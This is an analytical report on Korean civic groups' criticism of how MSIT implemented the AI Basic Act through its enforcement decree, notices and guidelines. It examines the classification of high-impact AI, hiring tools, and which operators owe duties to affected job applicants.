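# Korean civil society criticism that the AI Basic Act decree leaves too much to guidelines

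## The Act, its decree and guidelines, and the groups that objected

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the country's general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act provides state support for the AI industry, including for research, training data and industrial clusters. It also places duties on AI business operators, the companies that develop AI or offer products built on AI developed by others. Operators must tell users when a service runs on AI, label certain output, and manage the risks of high-impact AI. The Act defines high-impact AI as AI that may seriously affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights and is used in an area the Act lists.

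Much of the detail is in separate texts that the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) drafted during 2025. Civic and digital-rights groups pressed the ministry about those texts from April 2025 onwards. They worried mainly about people who are affected by an AI system but neither bought it nor run it, such as job applicants, patients and loan applicants.

### Four ranks of rule

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which ranks above its decree and guidelines and binds companies, ministries and courts. A company that breaches a duty under the Act can face an investigation, a corrective order and, for some breaches, a fine.

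The enforcement decree ranks below the Act. MSIT drafts it, and the President issues it after Cabinet discussion. The Constitution allows a presidential decree to cover matters that an Act delegates to it and matters necessary to carry out the Act. Within those limits a decree binds everyone, so a company that fails to meet a duty as the decree defines it has breached the Act. A court can refuse to apply a decree that goes beyond its delegation.

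A minister can issue a ministerial notice alone. Korean courts treat a notice as binding where an Act or decree delegates a specific matter to it, and otherwise mostly as an instruction to officials.

A guideline explains how the ministry interprets the law and how a company might comply. Nobody can be fined solely for departing from a guideline, and a judge can interpret the Act differently from the ministry.

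If the decree gave a rejected job applicant a right to an explanation from an employer that used a hiring tool, she could rely on that right in court. If only a guideline recommended the explanation, she could cite it as evidence of good practice, but the judge could disregard it. Because guidelines aren't binding, a narrow interpretation in a guideline also cannot take away anything the Act gives her. But MSIT both writes the guidelines and enforces the Act, and most companies will follow its interpretation long before any court tests it.

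Commentators sometimes confuse the legal status of the decree with that of the guidelines. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, written for privacy professionals, describes both as "interpretive rather than legally binding", which is true only of the guidelines. The law firm Baker Botts (2025) is more accurate in writing that the decree "gives legal force" to concepts in the Act. The difference matters for the Act's list of high-impact areas, which ends with a clause for other areas "as prescribed by Presidential Decree" in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. The decree can therefore add areas to the list, while a guideline can only explain those already on it.

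### From the first draft to the amended decree

Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that MSIT presented a draft of the decree to the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body, on 8 September 2025. Drafts of two notices and five guidelines followed on 17 September, according to the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee (2025). To the ministry's credit, anyone could therefore see how the decree, notices and guidelines fitted together four months before the Act took effect.

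The formal comment period on the decree ran for forty days, from 12 November to 22 December. The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release opening it, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also invited comments on the whole package, including the guidelines, until 21 January 2026. The government issued the final decree that day. The Act and the decree took effect on 22 January, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* reports that the National Information Society Agency, a public agency, published the guidelines the same day. Comments on the guidelines therefore closed one day before the finished guidelines appeared, so a comment sent in the last week had little chance of changing them.

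The decree soon needed amending because the National Assembly had revised the Act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect, and some of the new provisions required detail set by decree. MSIT announced a draft on 21 May 2026, due to take effect on 21 July. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes changes to public procurement of AI and to the definition of "AI-vulnerable groups", people who have difficulty using AI products and services. Neither change addresses the dispute over high-impact AI, operators' duties or labels.

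The definition of vulnerable groups does have some bearing on the dispute, though. The draft adds job seekers, women returning to work, farmers and fishers, and employees of small firms outside the capital region because they may be unable to afford capable AI services. The civil society groups had instead worried about employers using AI to screen job seekers. The Act promises vulnerable groups a part in making AI policy, which the critics had requested for affected persons, but it gives job seekers no claim against a company whose AI system rejects them.

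Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, legislators filed nine bills to amend the Act, on subjects including AI agents, labels and the management of workers (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). In early August, two were open for public comment and the other seven were with the Assembly's science and ICT committee.

### The groups and what they did

The four organisations that recur in this dispute include People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a general civic watchdog; Minbyun (Lawyers for a Democratic Society), an association of human rights lawyers that takes part through its Digital Information Committee; and the Institute for Digital Rights, which does research, policy work and public education.

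The fourth group, the Korean Progressive Network Center (Jinbonet), is now called the Digital Justice Network, according to the page about it from APC, an international network of such organisations. Activists founded it in 1998 to provide civic groups with network services and to campaign on privacy and data rights. An English summary of a June 2025 statement still used the old name, but the press was using the new one by November. Jinbonet also helped set up the Institute for Digital Rights in 2015, according to *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's June 2026 interview with the institute's director, Chang Yeo-kyeong. The two organisations are separate but share roots, so their agreement on a point is weaker evidence of broad support than agreement between unrelated groups would be.

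All four groups were active before the decree existed. In October 2024, 민변 디지털정보위원회, 정보인권연구소, 진보네트워크센터, 참여연대's *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024) set out their joint comments on the eleven AI bills then before the National Assembly. After the Act passed, they turned to the rules for implementing it. A joint submission to MSIT, which MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025) summarised on 2 April, asked for a wider definition of high-impact AI, more safeguards, and the inclusion of people the groups had recommended in the drafting process.

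By June, South Korea had a new president, Lee Jae Myung, who had promised full support for AI development. Five organisations, including PSPD, Minbyun and Jinbonet, responded with a statement that addressed issues well beyond the decree. According to MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025), they wanted rules for public authorities' use of AI, protection of personal data, compensation for people harmed by AI, action on unemployment, and control of military AI.

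On 25 September, eight days after the draft guidelines came out, PSPD posted a statement whose title called for sincere consultation and protection for citizens affected by AI's risks. The fullest statement, Korean civil society organisations' *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*, came on 29 December, a week after the formal comment period closed. About fifteen organisations signed it, and the list had grown to include trade unions, consumer bodies and human rights educators. Many of the same names appear on a press notice of 7 January 2026, 참여연대 등 13개 단체's *국가AI행동계획안에 대한 시민사회 의견서 공개 및 민주적 통제 장치 마련 촉구 기자설명회* (2026), which applied the demand for a voice for affected persons to the government's draft AI action plan.

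The groups spoke again on 23 January, the day after the Act took effect. A week later, Macao News' *Disagreements emerge over South Korea's 'world-first' AI law* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, reported that activists thought the law too weak, particularly against AI-generated pornography and child sexual abuse material, while startups complained about the cost of complying with it. In late March, civic groups formed a standing coalition, AI Civil Action, which Chang says has worked mostly on the Act.

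### What the groups object to

In the December statement, the groups argue that AI learns from data about people and is then used on people, yet those people "are afforded almost no opportunities to speak out" about how it is built and used. They list job seekers, workers, women, consumers, students and teachers as the affected people. They also accuse MSIT of relaxing the responsibilities of industry and state bodies and widening exemptions more than the Act required.

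Chang gives the idea more structure in *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (김, 2026), an interview of 5 January 2026. She wants affected people to hold rights of their own at three levels. For data, they should be able to know that a developer has trained AI on their data, and to opt out. For algorithms, they should have a right to an explanation, backed by companies' record-keeping and a regulator's power to investigate. The third level covers the long-term effects of AI in a given field. Chang's biggest complaint about the Act is that it excuses the hospitals and companies that use AI on people from responsibility by treating them as mere users.

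The groups' own words support a narrower complaint than that the decree leaves too much to guidelines. In their December statement, they mention guidelines once, to ask that human rights experts take part in writing them, and they don't argue that a guideline is the wrong kind of instrument.

Following the National Human Rights Commission, the groups wrote that the draft decree failed to specify high-impact areas "despite the law's delegation". This is an objection about form, but it is aimed at the decree rather than at the guidelines. Companies still have to find out whether a particular product counts as high-impact, and the Ministry of Science and ICT had announced that notices and guidelines would provide "specific standards, methods for fulfilling obligations, and best practices". According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the September draft already planned further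 guidelines on criteria, operators' responsibilities and impact assessments. The complaint that the decree leaves too much to guidelines is therefore a fair inference from what the groups wrote, though they did not state it directly.

Other objections are about what the rules say, and for these it hardly matters whether a rule is in the decree or the guidelines. Lee (2025) gives an example in *S. Korea*, an English digest of reporting for the business daily Hankyung. In August 2025 Hyundai Steel deployed robotic patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant, and critics saw them as a tool for watching workers. Under the draft decree and guidelines, surveillance technology that poses no direct harm to life or physical safety would generally fall outside the high-impact category. Moving that interpretation from the guidelines into the decree would leave workers worse off, because a court would then have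 to start from it.

Some of the criticism is about the Act itself rather than the decree. Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, told Hankyung that the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses outright, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, while the Korean Act bans nothing. He overstates the European ban on facial recognition in public places, which is aimed at live use by police and has exceptions. A decree could not add bans that the Assembly chose to leave out of the Act. By December the groups were backing a fallback that was possible by decree, in which emotion recognition at work and at school would be added to the high-impact list and regulated as high-impact AI.

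Every statement from April onwards also criticises who did the drafting. Chang told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that MSIT led a process that shut civil society out, and that nobody consulted the Human Rights Commission on the provisions about assessing AI's effect on fundamental rights. In the December statement, the groups objected more angrily to a smaller event, an explanatory session on the decree that MSIT held on 24 December, two days after the comment period closed. They took it to be a meeting for industry, but admit that this is a guess because nobody had made the discussion public. The timing is better evidence for their complaint, since two days is very little time to read forty days' worth of comments.

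### The Human Rights Commission's eight points

The National Human Rights Commission of Korea, a state body that can recommend changes to a ministry but cannot order them, gave its opinion on the draft decree on 21 December 2025. The groups' statement a week later summarises that opinion in eight points, four of which concern things the draft left out.

The Commission wanted the decree to define the high-impact areas concretely, and it wanted operators' duties to include protecting affected persons. It wanted impact assessments to check a system's intended purpose and to be repeated before any significant change in function, with a legal basis for public bodies to ask operators for the documents. It also wanted human rights experts to sit on the National AI Strategy Committee and to take part in conducting impact assessments and writing guidelines.

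The draft decree had specific provisions on the remaining four points, but the Commission thought they were wrong. Two of its objections were fairly technical. It wanted operators of high-impact AI to keep their records for ten years instead of five, and it wanted a "duty to make efforts to cooperate" changed to a duty to cooperate. The draft also let MSIT decline to investigate when it already had sufficient evidence, or when someone had filed a complaint for improper purposes. The Commission asked for these exceptions to be deleted because the Act had not authorised the decree to create any. This objection was that the decree did too much, rather than that it left too much to guidelines.

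The defence exclusion is the most serious of the four. The Act does not apply to AI used solely for national defence or national security, and it leaves the decree to define what that covers. Under the draft, the head of the National Intelligence Service, the Minister of National Defence and the Commissioner General of the National Police Agency would designate such AI themselves. The Commission objected that this made the exclusion arbitrary and too broad in a field where mistakes can cost lives, and asked for the National AI Strategy Committee to deliberate on each exclusion. MSIT notes in its press release that the EU AI Act also has a national security exclusion, but this does not address the Commission's objection to who decides what is excluded. The police are the hardest case, because European law regulates much police AI as high-risk, whereas the Commissioner General could take a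 system out of the Korean Act entirely.

The compute threshold decides which of the most powerful AI systems carry extra safety duties. The draft set it at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, counted cumulatively over the whole of a system's training. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data:

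$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens comes to roughly 10²⁶. A model with a hundred billion parameters trained on the same data comes to about 10²⁵, which is the European threshold and the one the Commission asked for.

MSIT justified the higher figure by citing American practice, including a Californian law on frontier AI that uses 10²⁶. According to the groups, the Commission argued that nothing in Korea reached that level. If so, the duty would have applied to no Korean system when it began. MSIT could reasonably answer that a threshold for the most powerful systems is meant to cover few of them and that training runs keep growing, but it would be conceding the Commission's point about the first year. In any case, the threshold is set in the binding decree, and guidelines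 played no part in setting it.

### The ministry's case

MSIT was open about its priorities. When the first draft came out, an official told Asia Business Daily that the ministry would flexibly "define and implement only the minimum necessary regulations". In the November press release, the ministry wrote of promoting AI rather than regulating it, in line with international trends and the needs of a growing domestic industry.

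Several practical arguments support the slogan. The first is that companies should not have to duplicate work, so a company that already meets similar duties under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, counts as having met those in the AI Basic Act. The second is that companies need clarity. MSIT says the notices and guidelines help companies that would otherwise have to guess at abstract provisions and might think the law requires more than it does. The third is that the rules should keep up with the technology. To that end, the ministry promised a support platform that would continue collecting opinions after January 2026 and use them in later revisions of the Act and the guidelines.

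The strongest reason for using guidelines is speed. Amending a decree requires another period of legislative notice and a return to the Cabinet, while a ministry can correct a guideline by publishing a new version. But a ministry that can quickly add an example that protects patients can remove it just as quickly, and the example does not improve a patient's standing in court while it is there. This flexibility most benefits those in regular contact with the ministry, and the support platform that MSIT described exists to resolve companies' difficulties with the law.

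The two sides' accounts of the consultation sound incompatible, but both may be accurate. MSIT says that more than 80 private-sector experts sat on its drafting task force and that it gathered opinions at 74 meetings. Its November announcement, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*, lists civic groups among those whose views the draft reflects. The groups did submit opinions repeatedly, but in April they had asked for people they recommended to take part in the drafting. The ministry's totals do not show how many of the experts, if any, the groups had recommended. Digital Today's *National AI Strategy Committee holds civil society meeting on AI Basic Society* reported that PSPD and the Digital Justice Network did get a meeting with the committee in 2026, but its subject was the government's AI action plan.

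## Which AI systems count as high-impact

Most of the protection that the groups want for job applicants and patients depends on whether an AI system is classified as high-impact. The Act doesn't require the maker of a hiring tool to manage its risks, provide human oversight or explain its criteria unless the tool is in that category.

Article 2(4) requires both a significant impact or risk and use in a listed area. The legal scholar Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, gives the ten areas, which are roughly:

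- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- healthcare delivery
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests
- judgments that significantly affect individual rights or obligations, such as hiring and loan review
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, such as eligibility for a service
- student evaluation, from preschool to secondary school

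A closing clause lets the President add further areas by decree.

The item on hiring and loans is the widest, because the Act gives those two only as examples. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a column for companies, the lawyer Lee Geun-woo (2026) argues that the same item could also cover staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting. It applies according to how a company uses AI, whatever its industry, so a car parts maker enters the hiring area once it screens applicants with AI. Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee was less sure how far the item extends, telling a Seoul seminar in November 2026 that it was still unclear whether personnel decisions after hiring, insurance pricing or automated investment counted, according to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026). Kang wanted a definition clear enough for companies to predict which uses count as high-impact, but did not want all of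 these uses to count.

### Who fills in the definition

The Act requires new high-impact areas, and the procedure for asking the ministry whether a system is high-impact, to be set by decree, but not standards and examples. Under Article 33(3), in the translation Park uses, the minister "may establish and disseminate guidelines" on those. The National Assembly therefore allowed the meaning of "significant impact" to be set in a text that does not bind courts, so criticism of that arrangement applies to the Act as well as to MSIT.

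Still, the wording is "may", so the ministry could have put more in the decree. The draft listed some factors for MSIT to weigh when a company asks for confirmation. CCIA, a Washington-based technology industry association, summarised them as the sector of use, the severity and frequency of the risk, earlier assessments, expert opinions and other relevant data. Such general factors would not settle many hard cases.

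The draft decree did not use the power to add areas, Lee reported for Hankyung in November 2025. In August 2026, Lee Geun-woo was still telling companies to check their systems against ten areas, so the final decree appears to have added none either.

Article 33(1) requires operators to check for themselves whether a system is high-impact before they provide it, and allows them to ask the minister for confirmation. Lee Geun-woo advises companies to record their reasons even when they conclude that a system is not high-impact, because otherwise they cannot prove that they checked. The ministry's support desk gives free advice but does not issue rulings. Only operators can request confirmation, so an applicant who suspects that a high-impact tool was used to reject her can complain to MSIT but cannot use Article 33 to make the ministry classify the tool.

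### Three hiring tools

Under the guideline on determining high-impact AI, a company first checks whether the system's use falls in a listed area and then judges whether its effect is serious enough, and a system must meet both conditions to count as high-impact. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) summarises the September 2025 draft, under which seriousness depended on which right was at stake and how far the AI raised the risk above its existing level. That comparison can favour the operator. If a firm's recruiters already reject people unfairly, a tool that is no worse adds little risk by this measure, even though the people it rejects are no better off.

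For the final guideline, Lee Geun-woo lists the reach and seriousness of the risk, its frequency, the consequences of a malfunction, and the degree to which a person actually intervenes. In hiring, human intervention largely determines whether a system counts as high-impact.

Suppose an employer has 400 applicants and 20 interview slots. A tool that corrects spelling in CVs leaves the choice of interviewees to the recruiter. Lee Geun-woo uses the same example and treats such a tool as a mere aid to human judgment, so it would fail the seriousness test. It arguably never reaches that test, since correcting a typo is not a judgment about anyone. (A tool that also gave the recruiter a count of each applicant's mistakes would be another matter.)

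A tool that rejects 380 of the applicants by itself is high-impact on any reading.

A tool that ranks all 400 applicants and leaves a recruiter to approve the list is harder to classify. The recruiter makes the decision if she reads the CVs and often departs from the ranking. But if she invites the top 20 without opening the other 380 files, the tool has rejected those applicants, just as the automatic tool would have.

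### Does a human in the loop take a system out?

Park reads the final guideline as largely excluding AI that lacks full autonomy, including systems that affect people's rights but have a human in the loop (a person who takes part in each decision). On that reading, the ranking tool would usually not count as high-impact. He cites MSIT's remark that few uses qualify at present, apart from self-driving cars at level 4 and above, which need no human driver within set conditions. Lee Geun-woo takes nearly the opposite view of the ranking tool, arguing that if staff simply adopt the AI's ranking, a person's sign-off is unlikely to make the effect less serious. Lee adds that a system that gives a person only an approve button leaves a record that the involvement was only formal.

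Much of the disagreement comes from the guideline's wording. In Park's summary, the entry for hiring covers "fully automated hiring", and the entries for electricity, drinking water and certain public services have a similar condition. The entry for loans instead covers certain types of review "significantly affected by AI", and the one for school tests and student records has no automation condition. Park's generalisation therefore fits hiring much better than lending or schools. Lee Geun-woo reasons from the general factors for seriousness, which depend on how much a person really intervenes. Whether the ranking tool counts as high-impact depends on whether hiring is still "fully automated" when a recruiter approves a list without reading it.

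The two may rely on different versions of the guideline. Park cites the version of 22 January 2026, and MSIT adopted a revised one on 29 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*.

Lee Geun-woo's view fits the Act better. Article 2(4) is about the effect on people, and an applicant whose CV goes unread is affected in the same way whether a person or the system issues the rejection. But Park's view is closer to how the ministry has described the scope. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate how narrow it is, since he favours lighter, sector-specific regulation and is not allied with the civil society groups. In November 2026 Kang was still asking for a clearer standard for cases where staff consult an AI score before deciding. A company that wants to avoid the duties can reasonably argue that they do not apply to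 it.

Under Park's reading, a system with a human in the loop usually falls outside the high-impact category. Oddly, this would let a vendor avoid the duty to put people in charge of overseeing high-impact AI by meeting part of that duty in advance. The vendor would also avoid the duties on explanation and record-keeping.

### Robot dogs and emotion recognition

In December 2025, Korean civil society organisations asked for a decree that names the high-impact areas concretely and adds emotion recognition at work and in schools. The existing list already covers some of this technology, such as software that scores candidates' facial expressions in video interviews, because it is AI used in hiring. Software that monitors whether employees seem bored or pupils are paying attention is harder to place, because the education item covers only the evaluation of students and no item covers monitoring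 at work. If the decree added such monitoring to the list, the guideline's seriousness test would still apply, and a vendor could argue that its software merely informs a manager or a teacher. The groups would also need a binding rule on human involvement to be sure that such systems are covered, but they did not ask for one in December.

Critics cite Hyundai Steel's robotic patrol dogs as an example of surveillance that escapes the rules. The robots fail the first test for high-impact status because workplace surveillance is not one of the ten areas, and the item on biometric data covers only criminal investigation and arrest. The item on judgments about individual rights might apply if managers used the robots' footage to discipline or dismiss people, but patrolling and recording alone would probably not be enough.

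The draft guidance generally excludes surveillance that causes no direct physical harm. That exclusion looks hard to defend in court, because Article 2(4) protects fundamental rights as well as life and physical safety, and privacy is a constitutional right in Korea. But a worker who won that argument would have passed only the seriousness test, and she would still need an area that covers the robots. Only the Act or the decree can supply one, so the groups are right to blame the decree for this problem, which has little to do with the guidelines.

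Oh Byung-il's complaint that the Act bans nothing is a matter for the National Assembly, because the closing clause of Article 2(4) only allows the decree to add uses to the high-impact list, and those uses remain lawful but carry duties. The European Union prohibits employers from using emotion recognition on staff except for medical or safety reasons. Under the groups' fallback, a Korean employer could still use it if the operator supplying the system met its duties.

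The EU compares less favorably with Korea on hiring tools than it did in 2025. It has postponed its rules on high-risk AI in hiring and credit scoring to December 2027, as Lee Kwang-wook (2026) told Korean companies in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*. Korea's duties for such systems are already law, though the grace period weakens them. The postponement does not affect the EU's bans.

### Overlap with other laws, and industry's objections

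According to Park, MSIT narrowed the guideline because of concern that the Act would duplicate other regulation. The decree fully or partly exempts operators that already comply with a sector law covering nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars, self-navigating ships or digital medical products. This is reasonable for reactors and diagnostic devices, which specialist regulators already examine.

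The argument is weaker for hiring. Since March 2024, the Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights, or ask for an explanation of it. A guideline that covers only fully automated hiring applies where applicants already have those rights, and leaves out cases where they lose them because a recruiter signs off on the decision. If MSIT wanted to avoid overlap with that Act, the guideline should have covered the cases it leaves out.

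CCIA thought the draft decree was too broad. It wanted the high-impact category to cover only systems that a company intends for use in a listed area. Otherwise, it argued, a general-purpose model with mostly harmless uses could become high-impact because of how one customer used it. That is a fair worry for the model's developer, but an employer can rank applicants with a general-purpose chatbot as easily as with a specialised tool, and under CCIA's wording the chatbot's developer would have no high-impact duties. The employer would probably have none either, because MSIT treats it as a user.

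CCIA also objected to the timetable for confirmation. The draft gave MSIT 30 days to answer and another 30 for complex cases, and CCIA counted up to 90 days in the limited cases where a company challenged the result. It proposed a quicker procedure, of perhaps 15 days, for systems clearly unlikely to be high-impact. Alternatively, it proposed a safe harbour that would let a company launch a system it reasonably judged not to be high-impact while waiting for an answer, without liability if MSIT later disagreed. The quicker procedure would do little harm to affected people, but if MSIT later decided that a system launched under the safe harbour was high-impact, anyone the system had rejected during the wait would have lacked the required protections.

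Much like the critics, CCIA asked MSIT to move three criteria from "low-tier guidelines into the legally binding text" for legal certainty. The duties for the most powerful AI systems depend on these criteria, which belong to a different part of the decree, but the reasoning applies equally well to high-impact AI.

### Revising the guideline

Companies have had trouble with the guideline too. Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026) reports that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026. Of these, 117 were about whether a system was high-impact, more than on any other topic except transparency. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the paper that people can reasonably differ over what counts as a "significant impact", and that the criteria should be in the Act or in a binding decree so that companies can predict how the law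 applies to them. Seon was worried about companies rather than applicants, but the complaint about guidelines implies the same change.

MSIT decided to revise the guideline instead. Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026) reported on 17 September that the ministry aims to publish the revision in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest, and hopes it will reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport. *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026) adds that the revision will clarify operators' duties to manage risk and protect users, and that one purpose is to reduce regulatory uncertainty. January 2027 is also the earliest the grace period can end, so companies may receive the new criteria just as fines become possible.

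This timetable weakens the argument that guidelines are quicker to change. The 2026 amendments to the decree took effect two months after MSIT announced them, while the guideline revision will take about four months from the first report at best, and could take nine. The comparison is rough, because MSIT had worked on the decree amendments before announcing them. The ministry did replace the first guideline within a week, but a substantial revision evidently takes longer.

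One of the bills filed in the summer of 2026 would change the Act itself. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other legislators want high-impact AI to include systems that significantly affect decisions on job placement, work allocation and personnel management, as 안 reported. The bill covers both employees and people who provide labour without being employees. It would resolve Kang's question about personnel decisions after hiring, and because it applies to any system that significantly affects such a decision, a manager's approval would not obviously exempt a system. It would cover Hyundai Steel's robots only if their recordings were used in these decisions, and it would not address emotion recognition in schools.

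A guideline that is easy to revise could help affected people. MSIT could replace "fully automated hiring" with the wording it uses for loans, which would bring most ranking tools into the high-impact category without a vote in the Assembly. But MSIT could also make or reverse that change without the legislative notice that lets critics object to a decree. So far the demand for revision has come largely from companies with products to classify, and the ministry has explained its purpose mostly in terms of their needs. The rule on human involvement would be safer in the decree, with a provision that approval counts as involvement only when a person has actually considered the case. The worked examples could stay in the guideline, where MSIT can update them as products change.

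## What operators must do, and whom they must protect

If a hiring tool does count as high-impact, Article 34(1) of the AI Basic Act gives the operators that supply it five duties. They must:

- make and run a plan for managing risks
- make and carry out a plan for explaining, as far as technically feasible, the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and an outline of its training data
- make and run a plan for protecting users
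- put people in charge of managing and overseeing the system
- keep documents that show what they did to make it safe and trustworthy

A sixth item covers anything else the National AI Strategy Committee resolves to add. The list does not include job applicants. Even the second duty only requires a vendor to have an explanation plan and follow it, and does not require anyone to tell a particular applicant why she failed.

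### Where the details are

The Act requires operators to take these measures "in accordance with Presidential Decree", so MSIT could have put the details in a binding text. It put most of them in lower-ranking documents. According to Park's comparison, the draft notice splits the five duties into ten headings, and the guideline splits those into 23 items.

| Duty in the Act | Headings in the notice | Examples from the guideline |
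|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Policy; organisation | Identify, analyse and handle risks; pass on information |
| Explanation | Grounds for results; training data; explanation policy | Developer prepares the material; reseller runs the policy |
| User protection | Development stage; operation stage | Test and monitor the system; collect feedback |
| Human oversight | Development stage; operation stage | Set standards for human involvement; inspect regularly; train staff |
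| Records | Documentation policy | Document the measures |

A notice can bind companies when an Act delegates a matter to it, but Article 34(2) rules that out here. The minister must publish the details of the measures but only "may recommend" that operators comply with them. A vendor therefore does not break the law by ignoring the notice. It still needs a risk management plan, and MSIT can investigate if it has none. If the plan is merely thin, however, the ministry has to base its case on the few words in the Act and the decree.

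The notice is weak because the National Assembly wrote "may recommend", but MSIT could have moved the most important items into the decree.

Making the 23 items binding would not have fixed everything, though. Park complains that they describe general procedures and take little account of what the AI is for. A vendor could work through all of them and still not know what to tell the people its AI affects. A rejected job applicant, for example, needs to know a hiring tool's criteria, whereas people who live near a nuclear plant need to know about safety standards, tests and past incidents.

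### One hiring tool, four parties

Park follows a hiring tool from a developer to a reseller, then to an employer that uses it, and finally to a job applicant.

| Party | EU AI Act | AI Basic Act as MSIT reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider, with high-risk duties | Operator, with high-impact duties |
| Reseller | Distributor, with lighter duties | Operator, with high-impact duties |
| Employer | Deployer, with duties towards applicants | User, whom the operators must protect |
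| Applicant | Affected person, whom the law protects | Affected person, to whom no operator owes these duties |

Once the EU's postponed rules apply in December 2027, a European employer will have to tell applicants about the tool, monitor how it works and assign people to oversee it. A Korean employer has none of these duties under the AI Basic Act, because MSIT counts it as a user.

The developer and reseller must protect the employer instead. Park thinks this gets the balance of power backwards, because the reseller may be a startup and the employer a large company that can protect itself by contract. Under one guideline item, operators should try to compensate users after an incident, though Park assigns this item to developers in his table and to resellers in his text. An employer could therefore expect some help if the tool went wrong, but applicants wrongly rejected by the tool could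 not.

### The Act's definitions and the ministry's reading

The Act recognises two kinds of operator. A development operator develops AI and provides it, and a use operator provides products or services using a development operator's AI. Lee Geun-woo (2026) warns in *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* that the term "use operator" is misleading, because a company does not become one just by using AI. For example, an employer that screens CVs internally with a bought tool is usually a user, not a use operator.

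An employer whose chatbot interviews candidates is harder to classify. Lee Geun-woo's test depends on whom the AI reaches, and the chatbot reaches the applicant directly. Under that test, the employer might be a use operator and the applicant its user, with the protections users get.

Park thinks MSIT has the definition wrong. He argues that "use operator" most naturally means a company that deploys AI, especially as the Assembly modelled the Act on European law, and that developers and resellers are not included. Courts could adopt his reading, since the guideline does not bind them. It suits the purpose of the Act better than MSIT's, but it fits poorly with the word "provides", because it is hard to say that an employer provides an AI service to the applicants it rejects.

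The Assembly and the ministry are therefore each responsible for part of the problem. The Assembly defined affected persons in Article 2(9) but focused operators' duties on users. Chang Yeo-kyeong of the Institute for Digital Rights told 김 that getting the term into the definitions and basic principles was an achievement in itself, though she admitted that it brought no specific protection. The ministry's guideline then excluded employers from the group with duties.

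Fixing one of these problems would not fix the other. If a court adopted Park's reading, the employer would have duties, but only to "users", and the applicant would have to argue that she was one. If the Assembly replaced "user" with "affected person", vendors would have to protect applicants, but the employer that decides whether to open their files would still have no duties to them.

A company that builds its own AI may escape duties even more completely than one that buys it. Kang Ji-won of Bae, Kim & Lee raised the case of a lender that assesses loans with its own model, ZDNet Korea reported in November 2026. The lender provides loans, not AI, so it could argue that it is neither kind of operator and need not tell applicants that AI assessed them. Kang did not endorse the argument and wanted clearer rules to exclude it. If it succeeded, applicants would be less protected than if the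 lender had bought the tool, because there would be no vendor with duties either.

The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, worries about the opposite result. In October 2026 it proposed 19 changes and objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same regulation as AI services for customers, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). Nine months after the Act took effect, lawyers and companies still disagreed about whether it covered in-house AI.

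### Dividing the work between developer and reseller

Article 26(3) of the draft decree treated a reseller as having complied with Article 34(1) if the developer had carried out some or all of the first three duties and the reseller had not significantly changed the system.

BSA (2025), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, asked MSIT to delete this provision and divide the duties by role. It argued that the draft seemed to excuse resellers from human oversight and record-keeping, which a developer cannot do for them because it does not know how the system is used in practice. It also found "significant change" too vague, because companies routinely configure and fine-tune the AI they buy.

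MSIT kept the provision, now in Article 27 of the final decree. According to Lee Geun-woo, it covers only risk management, explanation and user protection. The reseller must still arrange its own oversight, keep its own records and be able to show that the developer did the rest. This answers much of BSA's objection about oversight.

The guideline on determining high-impact AI also gives criteria for a significant change, including whether the original developer could have foreseen it and whether it alters the system's purpose or structure. Lee Geun-woo thinks a company that adds prompts and a document search to a general-purpose model would probably remain a use operator, while one that retrains the model to assess loans would become a developer. Park writes that neither the Act nor the guidelines explain how roles shift after such changes. That seems too strong given these criteria, although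 they leave much open to dispute.

BSA's main argument, that duties should go to whoever knows how a system works in use, is a bigger problem for MSIT because it would give many of the duties for a hiring tool to the employer, which MSIT has excused. A reseller may never meet an applicant or learn whether recruiters open the files. Yet under the guideline, vendors should monitor systems in operation, collect feedback and organise training, often in workplaces they don't run. CCIA similarly asked for developers to be separated from deployers, and for "user" to mean the final recipient of an AI service rather than a company that builds AI into its own. Both associations represent firms that sell AI and would gain from moving duties to their customers, but on this point their interests largely match the applicant's.

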